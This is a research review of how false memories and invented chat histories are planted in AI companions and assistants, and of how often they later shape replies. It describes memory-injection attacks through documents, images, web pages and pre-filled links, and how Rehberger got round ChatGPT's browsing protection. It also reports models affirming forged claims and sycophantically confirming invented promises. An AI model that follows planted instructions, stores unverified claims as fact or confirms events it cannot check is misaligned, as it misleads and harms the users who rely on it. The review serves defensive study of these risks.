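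The effect is large for so few records, but it was tested on only one pair of patients and one question. The retriever also compared texts by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, which favours records that look almost identical to the question. Dong and colleagues had found some of the same effect with retrieval by meaning. As they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, success on one hospital database fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second hospital database it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and for the shopping agent it hardly changed. Genuine records can therefore protect a store, but how well depends on the questions people ask and how the system searches.

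Press coverage has confused the two papers. TechRadar says MINJA achieved injection rates above 95% on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues used those models in their paper, while the main MINJA results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

If Ana's companion retrieves only a few records at a time, having many true records about her sister might keep a false one from being retrieved. This wouldn't happen if the companion loaded every record, or if the false record were about something Ana had never discussed, such as an old friend.

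Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues also tried checking records before storing them. A model helped to give each candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, and the system stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the check rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, all with perfect scores, and 54 of those 82 were attacks. Some of the hostile text gave plausible reasons for its claims, and the model accepted them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* similarly reports that confident-sounding falsehoods get high trust scores when the scores depend on wording. Scoring that also considered where a record came from resisted the attacks better, but a system can do this only if it has kept track of the source.

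MINJA does not transfer directly to most companions, because it relies on a memory that many users share. If Ana's companion keeps a store for her alone, a stranger's conversations never reach it. Dong and colleagues reply that an attacker could take over somebody's account, which is a realistic worry for companion apps. According to BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* (2025), one leak exposed authentication tokens, the credentials that keep a user logged in, and attackers could have used them to hijack accounts. Someone with Ana's token could tell her companion about a quarrel, and the system would record it as her own statement.

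### ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon Bedrock

Security researchers have planted memories in commercial products as well as in test systems. In 2024 Johann Rehberger did this in ChatGPT, whose memory feature was new. His post *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes three routes: a document in a connected online drive, an uploaded image, and a web page. The document and the image both worked. With the document, each point in a list of invented facts became a separate memory, and ChatGPT used them in a new conversation. Rehberger could create dozens of false memories at once, or delete all the real ones.

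At first, ChatGPT read the hostile text on the web page but did not call its memory tool. Rehberger took this as a sign that OpenAI had quietly added protection to browsing, but he soon found ways around it that sometimes worked. In one, the page also asked for an image, and ChatGPT both made the image and saved a memory. He saw no comparable protection for documents or images.

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not treat it as a security vulnerability. He disagreed, arguing that outsiders could alter data in a user's profile and so affect all of that user's later conversations. ChatGPT showed a notice when it updated its memory, and users could click it to see what had changed. Anyone who ignored the notice had to look through the memory settings to find out. OpenAI has since built a new memory system, so a demonstration on the 2024 version can't establish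 whether the same documents would work today.

The same kind of attack has worked on other products. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a paper that presents a rival memory system, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which hostile instructions lasted from one session to the next. The attack delayed the call to the memory tool, a method Rehberger had also used on ChatGPT. The delay helps the attacker because, by the time the tool saves the memory, the user has sent another message, and the request may look like the user's own. Dash and colleagues cite a February 2025 demonstration on Gemini by Rehberger and an October 2025 demonstration on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI applications, by the security group Unit 42.

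### Companies that plant recommendations

Businesses have started to do something similar for marketing. Some web pages have a button that offers an AI summary. Clicking it opens the reader's own assistant with a message already filled in, which the assistant processes immediately. In the cases Microsoft (2026) found, the message contained instructions to write a summary and to remember the company, usually as a source to trust or recommend.

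Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct messages of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were genuine businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools for making the buttons probably explain why so many firms adopted the idea. The tools' promoters advertise them as a way to build a presence in AI memory, much as websites have long tried to rank higher in search results.

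These links put their message where the user types, so they work even if the model never mistakes a document for an instruction. MPBench excludes attackers who can speak as the user, so its rates do not apply to these links. A rule like GAIA's, which accepts the user's own statements as evidence, would not stop them. If Ana clicked such a button on an article about sleep, her companion would receive the request to trust the website as though she had typed it.

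Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many readers clicked the buttons or how many assistants saved the message. It reports that success varied between assistants and over time, and that some attacks that had worked on its own Copilot no longer did. The count could also be too low, since it came from links in email and would miss buttons that appeared only on websites.

In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely and that most demonstrations come from researchers. He is one practitioner and gives no figures. He seems to have had criminals in mind, and Microsoft found none using the technique. His view and Microsoft's report can both be right if criminals have mostly left memory poisoning alone while marketing departments have taken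 it up.

The absence of known criminal cases is also weaker evidence than it would be for other kinds of attack. Kasabji points out that a planted memory may leave no malware or stolen password for security software to find. Microsoft could search for marketing links because the message was visible in each link's address, but hidden text in a personal email can't be found that way.

Companies already plant memories in AI assistants to promote themselves, though how often this works is unknown. Planting a false personal past in someone's companion is technically close to what researchers have done with other assistants, but neither Microsoft nor IT Pro describes a real case. An acquaintance with a grudge would also have a different motive from a marketing department, and would need to target one person.

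### Tampering with companion apps

An attacker might also go through the app. Many companion apps are a thin layer over another company's model. The developer supplies the character, interface and payment system, and manages logins and stored chats. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) reports on weaknesses in this layer. Oversecured, which sells software that scans apps for such flaws, did not name the apps because their developers had not fixed the flaws.

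One companion app accepts content from other apps on the same phone and displays it in the chat window without making it safe. A malicious app could use this to run its own code there, read the conversation and insert false messages, which makes this the finding closest to a false past. Williams (2026) reports in *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* that the app has more than 10 million downloads. Oversecured describes what the flaw would allow but reports no case of anyone using it.

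The effect of a false message depends on where the app keeps the conversation. If the message appears only on the screen, it misleads the user but does not affect the model or its stored memories. Ana might read that her companion never wants to hear about her sister again, even though the model never wrote that and no such memory exists. If the app also sends the altered conversation to the model with her next message, the model would receive the false line as part of the real conversation, and the memory writer could save a memory based on it. Oversecured does not say which would happen.

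The same audit found more ways to read conversations than to change them. Williams reports that it found 14 critical and 311 high-severity flaws in 17 companion apps on Google Play, and that in 10 of the apps an attacker could find a route to users' stored chats. One app contained a private key for its developer's cloud account, which anyone could extract by taking the app apart. Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* adds that the key might open the full chat database if the developer kept the database in the same cloud project. If the key also allowed changes, someone could use it to edit a user's history directly, but the published accounts do not describe a test of this.

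Reading a user's chats can still help someone plant a false memory. Biometric Update describes two earlier exposures, one of 43 million messages from more than 400,000 users and another of 300 million messages from 25 million users. A stranger who had read Ana's chats would know that she has a sister, that a visit fell through and that she was cross about it. The stranger could use those details to write an email containing a much more believable falsehood than they could by guessing.

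Few studies have looked at tampering in companion apps specifically. In *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026) identified 489 apps and examined 30 closely through their ordinary user interfaces, but did not assess server or model security. Sixteen of the 30 let users create companions and share them publicly. When someone talks to a companion that a stranger has shared, the model reads the stranger's description of the character, which is another source of outside text. The study did not test whether these descriptions could lead to false memories.

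Landerer, Martinez and colleagues examined 20 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Eight of them, used on more than 1,500 websites, did not verify the chat history they received, so a person could send the chatbot a conversation that had never taken place. A companion app that accepted whatever history the phone sent would have the same weakness, and an attacker could give the model a false chat history without writing anything to its persistent memory.

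## How invented history at the start of a conversation takes hold

Planted history is invented earlier dialogue or claimed past events placed in a session, usually near its start. A forged chat history is one form. Planting history doesn't require access to persistent memory, and often there is no attacker. Ana can do it to her own companion by misremembering a conversation and describing it as she remembers it.

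The simplest form of invented history is a claim about an earlier session, such as "you promised me last week". Another is a false transcript. The user might paste one into a message, or someone might alter the stored conversation that the app sends to the model, so that invented lines appear as the companion's own. A third is a record imported from another service, which includes any mistakes the old companion made. The last is an opening scene that gives the companion a past, such as growing up on the user's street. Such a scene is harmless as long as it stays an agreed fiction.

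Invented histories can be long. *MemTrapBench* (2026), a benchmark for mistakes in how models use memory, calls for 20 to 30 rounds of emotionally charged dialogue built around a false fact, followed by a message meant to trigger a mistake.

### Why the model can't check its own past

The app resends the conversation with each new message, and it also supplies the labels that mark each turn as the user's or the assistant's. If a forged reply appears under the assistant's label, the model has no other copy of the conversation to check it against, and continues from the text it was given.

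Claims about earlier sessions are harder still. Let c stand for everything in the context window and y for the reply. The model produces its reply from the probabilities

P(y | c)

Suppose Ana says that her companion made her a promise last week. Either it did and the system failed to save the promise, or it never made one. If Ana's message is the same in both cases and the store contains nothing relevant, c is identical, and so is the probability of every possible reply. A better model could detect some implausible claims, such as a promise to come round for dinner, but it couldn't tell a forgotten promise from an equally plausible invented one.

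Searching the store helps only if the system would have kept a real promise. Let p be the probability, before searching, that the promise was real, and s the probability that the system would have saved a real promise and would now find it. If the search finds nothing, then

P(real | no record) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

If a claimed promise has a 50% chance of being real before the search, for example, and the system saves and finds 90% of real promises, an empty search lowers that chance to about 9%. If the system saves and finds only 30%, the chance is still about 41%. An empty search of Lita's observations about its users would be weak evidence, because the program had discarded most of them.

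### Replika accounts with invented lives

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested how the companion app Replika responds to vulnerable or high-risk users. Because companion apps often behave differently on a new account, the researchers first gave each test account an invented history.

The researchers used a language model to write nine characters. Eight had an eating disorder, depression, an anxiety disorder or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and the ninth was an incel, a member of an online community known for hostility to women. A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then played each character on a paid Replika account set to boyfriend or girlfriend mode. For 40 exchanges, the character talked about childhood, work, friends, hobbies and current difficulties,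 as if on a first date.

Replika saved details from these conversations, and the researchers could see those details in the app's settings. Replika also used them in later replies. When one character with PTSD mentioned a daughter who loved building things, Replika asked whether she was interested in working on cars "like you do".

The study then used 25 scenarios, each limited to 15 turns. Every character went through four scenarios that matched its condition, such as a plan to skip meals or nightly drinking to cope with flashbacks, and five that all the characters shared, such as giving the companion bank details. The study collected 1,674 pairs of messages and replies, and GPT-5 labeled each reply as harmful or not.

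Juneja and Lomidze report that 15.2% of Replika's replies were harmful, although their breakdown by condition gives about 14.2%. Rates ranged from 7.3% for the characters with anxiety to 26.6% for those with eating disorders. The usual problem was too much agreement. Replika supported or mirrored the user in 90.9% of its replies, and when a character announced a risky plan, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful. In a repeat of the test on Character.ai, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful.

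GPT-5's labels agreed with human judgments on 86.8% of the 250 pairs the researchers checked. This is weak evidence that the labels are reliable, because calling every reply harmless would have scored about 85% if those pairs resembled the rest.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of the planted history, because every account had one, including those on Character.ai. Testing that effect would require running the same characters and scenarios on fresh accounts as well. The harmful replies could have come from the planted history, the romantic setting, the scenarios or Replika's general tendency to agree. The study does show that a commercial companion can take in an invented life from 40 ordinary exchanges, without any hidden instructions.

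### Forged replies and false authority

*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers held 15-turn conversations with three lightweight models about well-established facts, such as one plus one making two. The first four turns were truthful. At the fifth, the researchers introduced a falsehood in one of five ways, then measured how often the model affirmed it from that turn to the end.

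| How the falsehood reached the model | GPT-5.4 Mini | Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the model's own earlier reply, which the researchers had rewritten | 0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| As a chain of reasoning in the new message | 0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| As a finding from a paper that the user cited | 0% | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| As a verified search result, apparently from the system | 0% | 68.2% | 15.8% |
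| As an order to treat the falsehood as true | 0% | 94.0% | 84.2% |

The rewritten reply is the closest match to planted history, and it hardly ever worked. But the models had learned the correct answers in training, and no model's training data contains what a companion said to Ana last week. A forged promise would therefore probably work much more often than a forged answer to a sum.

In a further test that supports this reading, Giovanny and colleagues compared the probabilities that the GPT-5.4 base model gave to correct answers before and after a falsehood appeared in a shortened history. The correct answer usually became less likely but remained the most likely. For one plus one, however, the model switched to the false answer. The researchers suggest that models keep the correct answer when it starts with a large enough lead. The correct answer about a private event that the system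 never recorded has no such lead.

The apparent source of a claim also mattered, at least for Gemini, which affirmed the same falsehood almost three times as often when it seemed to come from the system as when the user cited a paper. The exact ratio is uncertain because the rate for the cited paper fell to zero in a small rerun with more randomness in the sampling. The system version also carried a conspicuous label, which may have contributed to the difference.

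After affirming a falsehood, models often did so again. In 26.1% of the Gemini conversations where the model affirmed the falsehood at least once, it never returned to the truth within the 15 turns, compared with 5.5% for GLM. In more than 80% of the conversations where the model did return to the truth, it later affirmed the falsehood again.

An app can at least detect rewritten replies. Giovanny and colleagues tried a defense in which the app computes a hash of the conversation after each turn. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Before the next turn, the app computes the hash again, and if the two differ, it restores the last clean copy. Their follow-up, *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026), reports that checks of this kind caught all 126 alterations per model with no false alarms. The design nearly guarantees this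 result, as long as whoever alters the conversation can't also replace the hash.

Many products may lack even this protection. Giovanny and colleagues cite research by Kaya and colleagues on website plugins that accepted unverified chat histories. In that research, forging the history made prompt injection three to eight times as successful.

A hash can't detect the other forms of planted history, in which Ana types a false claim, pastes an invented transcript or imports a mistaken record. The app correctly stores what she supplied, and the hash shows only that nobody has changed the text since, not that the events took place. Software that looks for suspicious wording is a poor substitute, because the standard defenses of this type in the follow-up study flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions.

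### Conversations that build up and personas that fade

A long invented history might have effects that a single forged reply doesn't. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and about whether to help with sensitive requests. They then had the models debate another model that took the opposite side, and asked again. After ten rounds, GPT-5 had shifted its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. Both also chose different actions in a related task in about 40% of cases.

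When the other model used one-sided persuasion, stated positions moved within the first few rounds and then levelled off, while actions kept changing as the conversation continued. GPT-5 was less affected by reading long texts without debate, shifting its stated position on political questions 13.5% of the time.

The debates in this study were real, but a model given a forged transcript of the same debate as its history would continue from the same text, so its position should shift by about as much. A planted history is therefore dangerous even if it contains no false claim that anyone could look up. Twenty pages in which the companion gradually comes to agree that Ana's family treats her badly could affect its advice more than one sentence saying so.

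Real history can also make a model more agreeable. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks. The researchers then gave five models ten requests for advice, adapted from online posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted the replies that didn't suggest any fault. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such replies 30% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 36%.

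Adding a memory profile, a set of notes extracted from a student's conversations, was associated with an increase in agreeableness of 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. Adding the full conversations was associated with much smaller increases of 12 and 2 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think the instruction may matter more than the notes. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile, and GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either. The notes came from real conversations, so the results don't show what false notes would do.

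Research on personas, however, suggests that a model's opening instructions can lose influence during a conversation. A persona is the character that those instructions tell the model to play. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models played their personas less faithfully as a conversation went on. They showed less knowledge of the character, followed its style less closely and became less consistent, and their personality scores moved back towards those of the model without a persona. This happened well before the conversations filled the context window. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the model's attention to the opening instructions weakens as other text accumulates.

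The model's default character can drift too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes research in which models moved away from their usual assistant persona during long conversations, particularly with vulnerable users. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding sessions and found drift in models from several companies, though some barely changed. Compaction did not reliably reverse the drift.

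These findings are compatible if later conversation gradually outweighs the opening. A planted past that appears only in the opening scene should fade as the conversation moves on, but one that the user and companion keep mentioning should last, because each mention adds recent text that supports it. Personas also faded faster in conversations about a task than in those about the persona itself, and people talk to companions largely about themselves and the relationship. An invented shared past would therefore probably last longer in a companion than in a coding assistant. This remains a prediction, because no study cited here tests the two effects against each other.

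Persistent memory helps an invented history last. The history's influence fades during a session, but a saved record can restore it to full strength at the start of the next one.

### A promise that Ana remembers

Suppose Ana opens a session with "You promised last week that you'd help me write my resignation letter." She is sincere but mistaken. She had complained to her companion about work, but the offer to help with a letter came from a friend.

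The companion replies that it did promise, apologises for forgetting, and starts a draft. Ana and the companion have now both said that the promise took place. At the end of the session, compaction turns the conversation into a summary: "Ana is resigning. The companion promised to help with her letter." Because summaries tend to keep repeated claims, as Dash and colleagues point out, the companion's agreement makes the promise more likely to survive. A hash check finds nothing wrong, because nobody has altered the conversation.

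The summary also leaves out that the promise was only Ana's claim. When the app places the summary at the start of the next session, the promise appears as background from the system rather than as something Ana said. In the experiment with false facts, Gemini readily affirmed information from this kind of source. Ana never decided to leave her job, but a promise to help with a resignation letter implies that she did, so the companion may open by asking whether she has handed in her notice.

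The companion could have answered her in three ways.

| Reply | If the promise was real | If there was no promise |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, I promised." | Correct, but only by luck | Creates a false backstory and may add a decision Ana never made |
| "No, I never promised that." | Wrongly tells Ana that her memory is at fault | Correct, but only by luck |
| "I can't find a record of that." | Correct, and leaves room for a lost record | Correct, and doesn't confirm the promise |

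Accepting the claim is the easiest reply for a system that tends to agree. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for excessive personalisation, treats this as a form of sycophancy. It tests whether a model will confirm or add to invented events by asking if it remembers them, sometimes with specific dates, places and emotions.

If the companion flatly denies the promise, it avoids that mistake but claims knowledge it doesn't have. It could also easily back down and apologise for the promise if Ana insisted. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure.

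Only the third reply is accurate in both cases, provided the system has searched, since a model can give that reply without doing so. "I can't find a record" is also safer than "no record exists", because a search can miss a stored record.

Systems with good memories don't necessarily answer "I don't know" when they lack the answer. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared several memory systems and found that when the most accurate one was wrong, it gave a specific wrong answer 93.9% of the time rather than "I don't know". The figure for the least accurate system was 62.7%. The most accurate system still invented fewer answers overall, but a user would have little warning when it did.

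Developers can instruct a model to admit when it doesn't know something. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a paper on memory for fictional characters, uses evaluation prompts that instruct the model to say it doesn't know or can't confirm something when the history is insufficient. They also instruct it to piece together an answer from scattered memories where it can, so that it doesn't give up too soon. The prompts forbid role-play as well. A companion can't follow that rule all the time, but it would have to step out of character when a question concerns the user's real past.

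The main drawback of this reply is that Ana might feel hurt if she believes she and the companion agreed on something important. The companion can soften this by helping with her present request: "I can't find that conversation, but I'm happy to help now. Have you decided to leave?" The question lets Ana correct the assumption that would otherwise have entered the summary.

The summary then needs to preserve the uncertainty, for example as "Ana recalls a promise of help with a resignation letter; no record found; she has not decided to resign." If compaction shortens this to "promised to help Ana resign", the next session will start with the same invented history, even though the companion answered her correctly.

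## How a false memory changes later conversations

A false memory can cause lasting harm only if the system stores it, the system later loads it into the context window of another session, and the model lets it shape a reply. A summary that wrongly says "promised to help Ana resign" could sit in her companion's store for a year without harming her if the system never retrieves it.

Each condition has its own rate. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the system stores the false record. Of the records it stores, the retrieval rate is the share it brings back later. Of the records it brings back, the usage rate is the share that affect what the model says or does. Each rate counts only the cases that got through the stage before, so the chance that an attempt has a later effect is their product:

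P(effect) = P(write) × P(retrieval | write) × P(usage | write and retrieval)

The write rate only sets an upper limit on harm. A system that stored every falsehood but never retrieved one would have a write rate of 100% and mislead nobody. MPBench combined retrieval and usage in one figure, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues measured the write, retrieval and usage rates separately in May 2026. They call the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false record has no effect until the system retrieves it in a later conversation.

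### Write rates for six models

The researchers built 700 test cases, each pairing a document with a goal, which is the false memory that the attacker wants the system to store about the user. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and company filings. In 500 cases, the attacker had a behaviour goal about the user's tastes, opinions or circumstances, such as a favourite soft drink, a diabetes diagnosis or a plan to leave a partner without warning. The other 200 cases had action goals about how an assistant should use its tools, such as a supposed wish to have backups sent to an outside server.

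Every document contained the same reusable passage with a different goal filled in. The researchers had refined this passage automatically, using separate documents and other models. A write counted as successful only if a judge model found that the stored memory had the intended meaning. With no added defences, the write rates were:

| Model | Behaviour goals, memory tool | Behaviour goals, separate manager | Action goals, memory tool | Action goals, separate manager |
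|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

With a separate manager, the false claim has to get into the model's reply, and the manager then has to pick it out as worth keeping. The attack can fail at either point, which probably explains the lower rates.

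Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest to fool, and it often told the user that the document contained a request to save something. The other models usually answered the user's question without mentioning the request. But part of Sonnet's resistance came from its software setup. In a test on 100 of the cases, the researchers gave three of the models each other's instructions, memory tools and document formats. Sonnet's write rate was 36% in a Claude-style setup and 77% in a GPT-style one. GPT-5.5's was 97% in its usual setup and 3% in the Claude-style one. A companion's developer writes the instructions and memory code, so the name of the underlying model is a poor guide to how easily the companion stores a falsehood.

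Among the behaviour goals, invented personal details were the hardest to store for every model with a memory tool. A false story about Ana's sister would belong in this group.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested 25 cases by hand on each of four live products. The false memory appeared in 24 cases on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude, 22 on Kimi and 16 on Gemini. The researchers chose only attacks that had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general. If the laboratory setup matched the products closely, nearly all of the attacks should have worked again, and they did on every product except Gemini. Gemini sometimes replied that it couldn't form memories although the feature was on, and sometimes that it had saved a memory when none was visible. The researchers checked only whether the false memory was saved, not whether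 the live products later used it.

### Related and unrelated questions

For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the goals, half behaviour goals and half action goals. They put the false memories in the store themselves because Sonnet had saved too few for a fair comparison. To get realistic wording, they asked each model directly to save the claim and used its version. When a model refused, they used the wording from one that had agreed.

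Each test then opened a new session without the original document. For behaviour goals, a simulated user had a conversation of three to six turns. For action goals, an assistant built on OpenClaw did a task in a workspace full of files. Half of the sessions were on a topic related to the false memory, though the user's questions didn't give it away, and half were on something else. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve.

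| Later session | Retrieval rate across the six models | Usage rate across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Related conversation | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Unrelated conversation | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Related task | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Unrelated task | 13–18% | 6–17% |

The false memory was already in the context window when the researchers measured usage, so the low figures for unrelated sessions mean that models mostly ignored it when it was irrelevant.

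The paper's best-known figure, 60% to 89%, is the usage rate in related tasks, which counts only false memories that the system retrieved. It is easy to misread because the paper's introduction calls it a retrieval rate, and the conference abstract by Pulipaka and colleagues presents it as a share of all successful injections. The figure also does not cover unrelated tasks, where the models seldom acted on the false memory.

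A judge model assessed whether each session reflected the planted claim. Its judgments matched human ones in 97.5% of the tasks checked, but agreed less closely for conversations, where influence is a matter of degree. It rated the influence as strong in 76 of the 91 DeepSeek conversations that showed any, and in 32 of the 42 for GPT-5.4.

The way a companion retrieves memories affects how often a false one turns up in unrelated conversations. When the researchers used similarity search on a store of 40 to 60 memories and fetched the top five, false behaviour memories came up in 3% to 6% of unrelated conversations. Fetching the top 15 raised this to 34% to 44%, because the search always returns the number of memories requested, however poor the match. The diary companion in *MemUse* fetches ten. A system that loads every record, as Hermes did in MPBench, has a retrieval rate of 100%.

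### From three rates to one

For GPT-5.5 with a memory tool and a related conversation, the three published rates give

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

So about half of the attempts to plant a false memory would affect a later conversation on the same subject. This figure is approximate because the write rate comes from the attack, while the other two rates come from memories the researchers put in the store themselves.

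Pulipaka and colleagues also followed the memories that the attack had really written. In 100 related cases, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory every time, the retriever returned 95 of them, and the model used 58. With every memory loaded into the context window, it used 54. Both results are close enough to 50% for samples of this size. The same analysis covered five of the six models:

| Model | Stored, related conversations | Stored, retrieved and used: related conversations | Unrelated conversations | Related tasks | Unrelated tasks |
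|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 41.0% | 1.0% | 63.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 58.0% | 0% | 65.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 52.0% | 0% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 73.9% | 0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 66.0% | 3.0% |

GPT-5.4 stored far more false memories than Sonnet, but it used fewer than half of those that were retrieved, while Sonnet used more than four-fifths. Ranking the models by how often they store false memories would therefore put these two in the wrong order for their effect on later conversations.

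Sonnet's result for tasks was only 3% almost entirely because it stored so few of the false memories. It stored three of the 100 and acted on all three. When the researchers put memories in the store themselves, Sonnet still acted on 60% of them in related tasks, the lowest rate of the six. Its caution about documents would therefore do little against a false record that got into the store another way, such as through a misreading, a hijacked account or the user's own mistake.

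*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found a similar gap between storage and action in agents that had first built up five days of ordinary office memories. On average, the agents stored 98% of the planted records, and the attack affected their later behaviour 60% of the time. Two of the memory systems, Mem0 and ExpeL, stored fewer of the planted records than the others because they rewrite material before saving it, which sometimes removed the attacker's content.

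### Why a relevant falsehood is hard to ignore

When Ana asks for help with her guest list, the model can write it using the false record about her sister, which appears to describe her family situation. If she asks for a soup recipe, the record is irrelevant, and using it would make the reply worse.

Pulipaka and colleagues call this contextual assimilation. Models learn in training to use background about the user, and a false record that is relevant to the question looks just like useful background. True memories can cause trouble in the same way. The researchers found that models in the affected conversations treated an invented health condition, religious practice or money problem as a fixed requirement and rebuilt the answer around it. Models also recommended brands that the user supposedly liked, and slanted answers toward an invented political opinion when the question touched on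 that subject.

A model that doesn't use a false memory usually doesn't mention it either. In the tasks where GPT-5.4 didn't act on the planted goal, it openly refused in 6 cases and carried on without comment in 94. Sonnet refused more often, in 49 of 134 cases. When the model says nothing, the user doesn't find out about the false memory, and it stays in the store, where a later request may make it relevant.

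### Conversations about the user's own life

People talk to companions largely about themselves, so a false record about the user's life should be relevant more often in a companion than in a general assistant. This is an inference, because Pulipaka and colleagues tested assistants, not companions.

A small calculation shows how much it could matter. Let r be the share of a user's conversations that are related to the false record. Write R₁ and U₁ for the retrieval and usage rates in related conversations, and R₀ and U₀ for the rates in unrelated ones. Once the record is in the store, the share of conversations it affects is

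r × R₁ × U₁ + (1 − r) × R₀ × U₀

With GPT-5.5's rates, R₁ × U₁ is about 0.50 and the second term is zero, so the falsehood affects a share of conversations equal to about half of r. If someone uses an assistant for work and mentions family in 2% of conversations, a falsehood about a sister would affect about 1% of them. If Ana talks about her family in 40% of her conversations, it would affect about 20%. The 2% and 40% are invented, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on the model's exact rates as long as unrelated conversations add almost nothing to either result.

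Some of the evidence is consistent with this. Replika brought up saved details from its test users' invented lives when they were relevant to the conversation. In the sleeper study, invented personal details were hard to plant, but once planted they influenced 40% of conversations, averaged over the six models and over related and unrelated conversations together. Only product promotions had a higher rate, at 41.5%.

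A companion also has fewer ways to find out that it is wrong. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant convincing false records in an agent's memory. The agent often retrieved one and still gave the right answer, because it could get the true value from a tool. The paper is a student project report, so it carries limited weight, but the mechanism is plausible. A companion can look up a train time, but it has no tool for checking whether two sisters are on speaking terms.

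Ana can correct the companion, unlike a simulated user in a benchmark, who follows a script. But she will do so only if she notices the false premise, which contextual assimilation tends to hide.

### Many sessions, newer models

The sleeper study tested each memory in only one later session. A companion's memory store lasts for months, and in that time the system adds new records and may rewrite old ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed planted text over much longer periods. It mainly used GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model than any in the sleeper study, connected to five open-source memory systems.

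They built 155 sequences of sessions, some as long as 60 sessions, from everyday tasks in office work, travel, banking and the chat service Slack. In each run, the attacker's text appeared once, at the end of something the agent read through a tool. Everything after that was ordinary work. For sequences that stayed within one kind of task, the results were:

| Memory system | Runs in which the text was stored | Later tasks in which it was retrieved | Tasks affected, of those with retrieval | Tasks affected, of all later tasks | Runs with at least one affected task |
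|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the systems stored the attacker's text almost every time, yet the share of later tasks affected ranged from under 8% to 21%. Graphiti almost always stored the text, but this had little effect on later tasks. In one banking run the researchers inspected, it had kept the text word for word, but its retriever returns short facts about how things are related, and those facts left the text out.

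The last two columns show how often a false memory interfered, as a share of later tasks, and whether it ever did, as a share of runs. With A-MEM, about a fifth of later tasks were affected, but nearly half of the runs had at least one affected task. With Letta, the two shares are almost equal. This suggests that when a false memory affected a Letta run, it did so repeatedly, although the affected runs may also have been longer than the rest.

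These rates are lower than those in the sleeper study, but the comparison doesn't show that newer models are safer, because Yang and colleagues planted instructions about tasks and counted every later task, whether or not it suited the attack. When they tuned the text to each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose to 44.0% for A-MEM and 46.3% for Letta. Letta retrieved the tuned text only slightly more often, but the model acted on it in 64.1% of the tasks where it was retrieved, up from 23.6%. Text tuned on GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on three other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and GLM-5.3-Flash.

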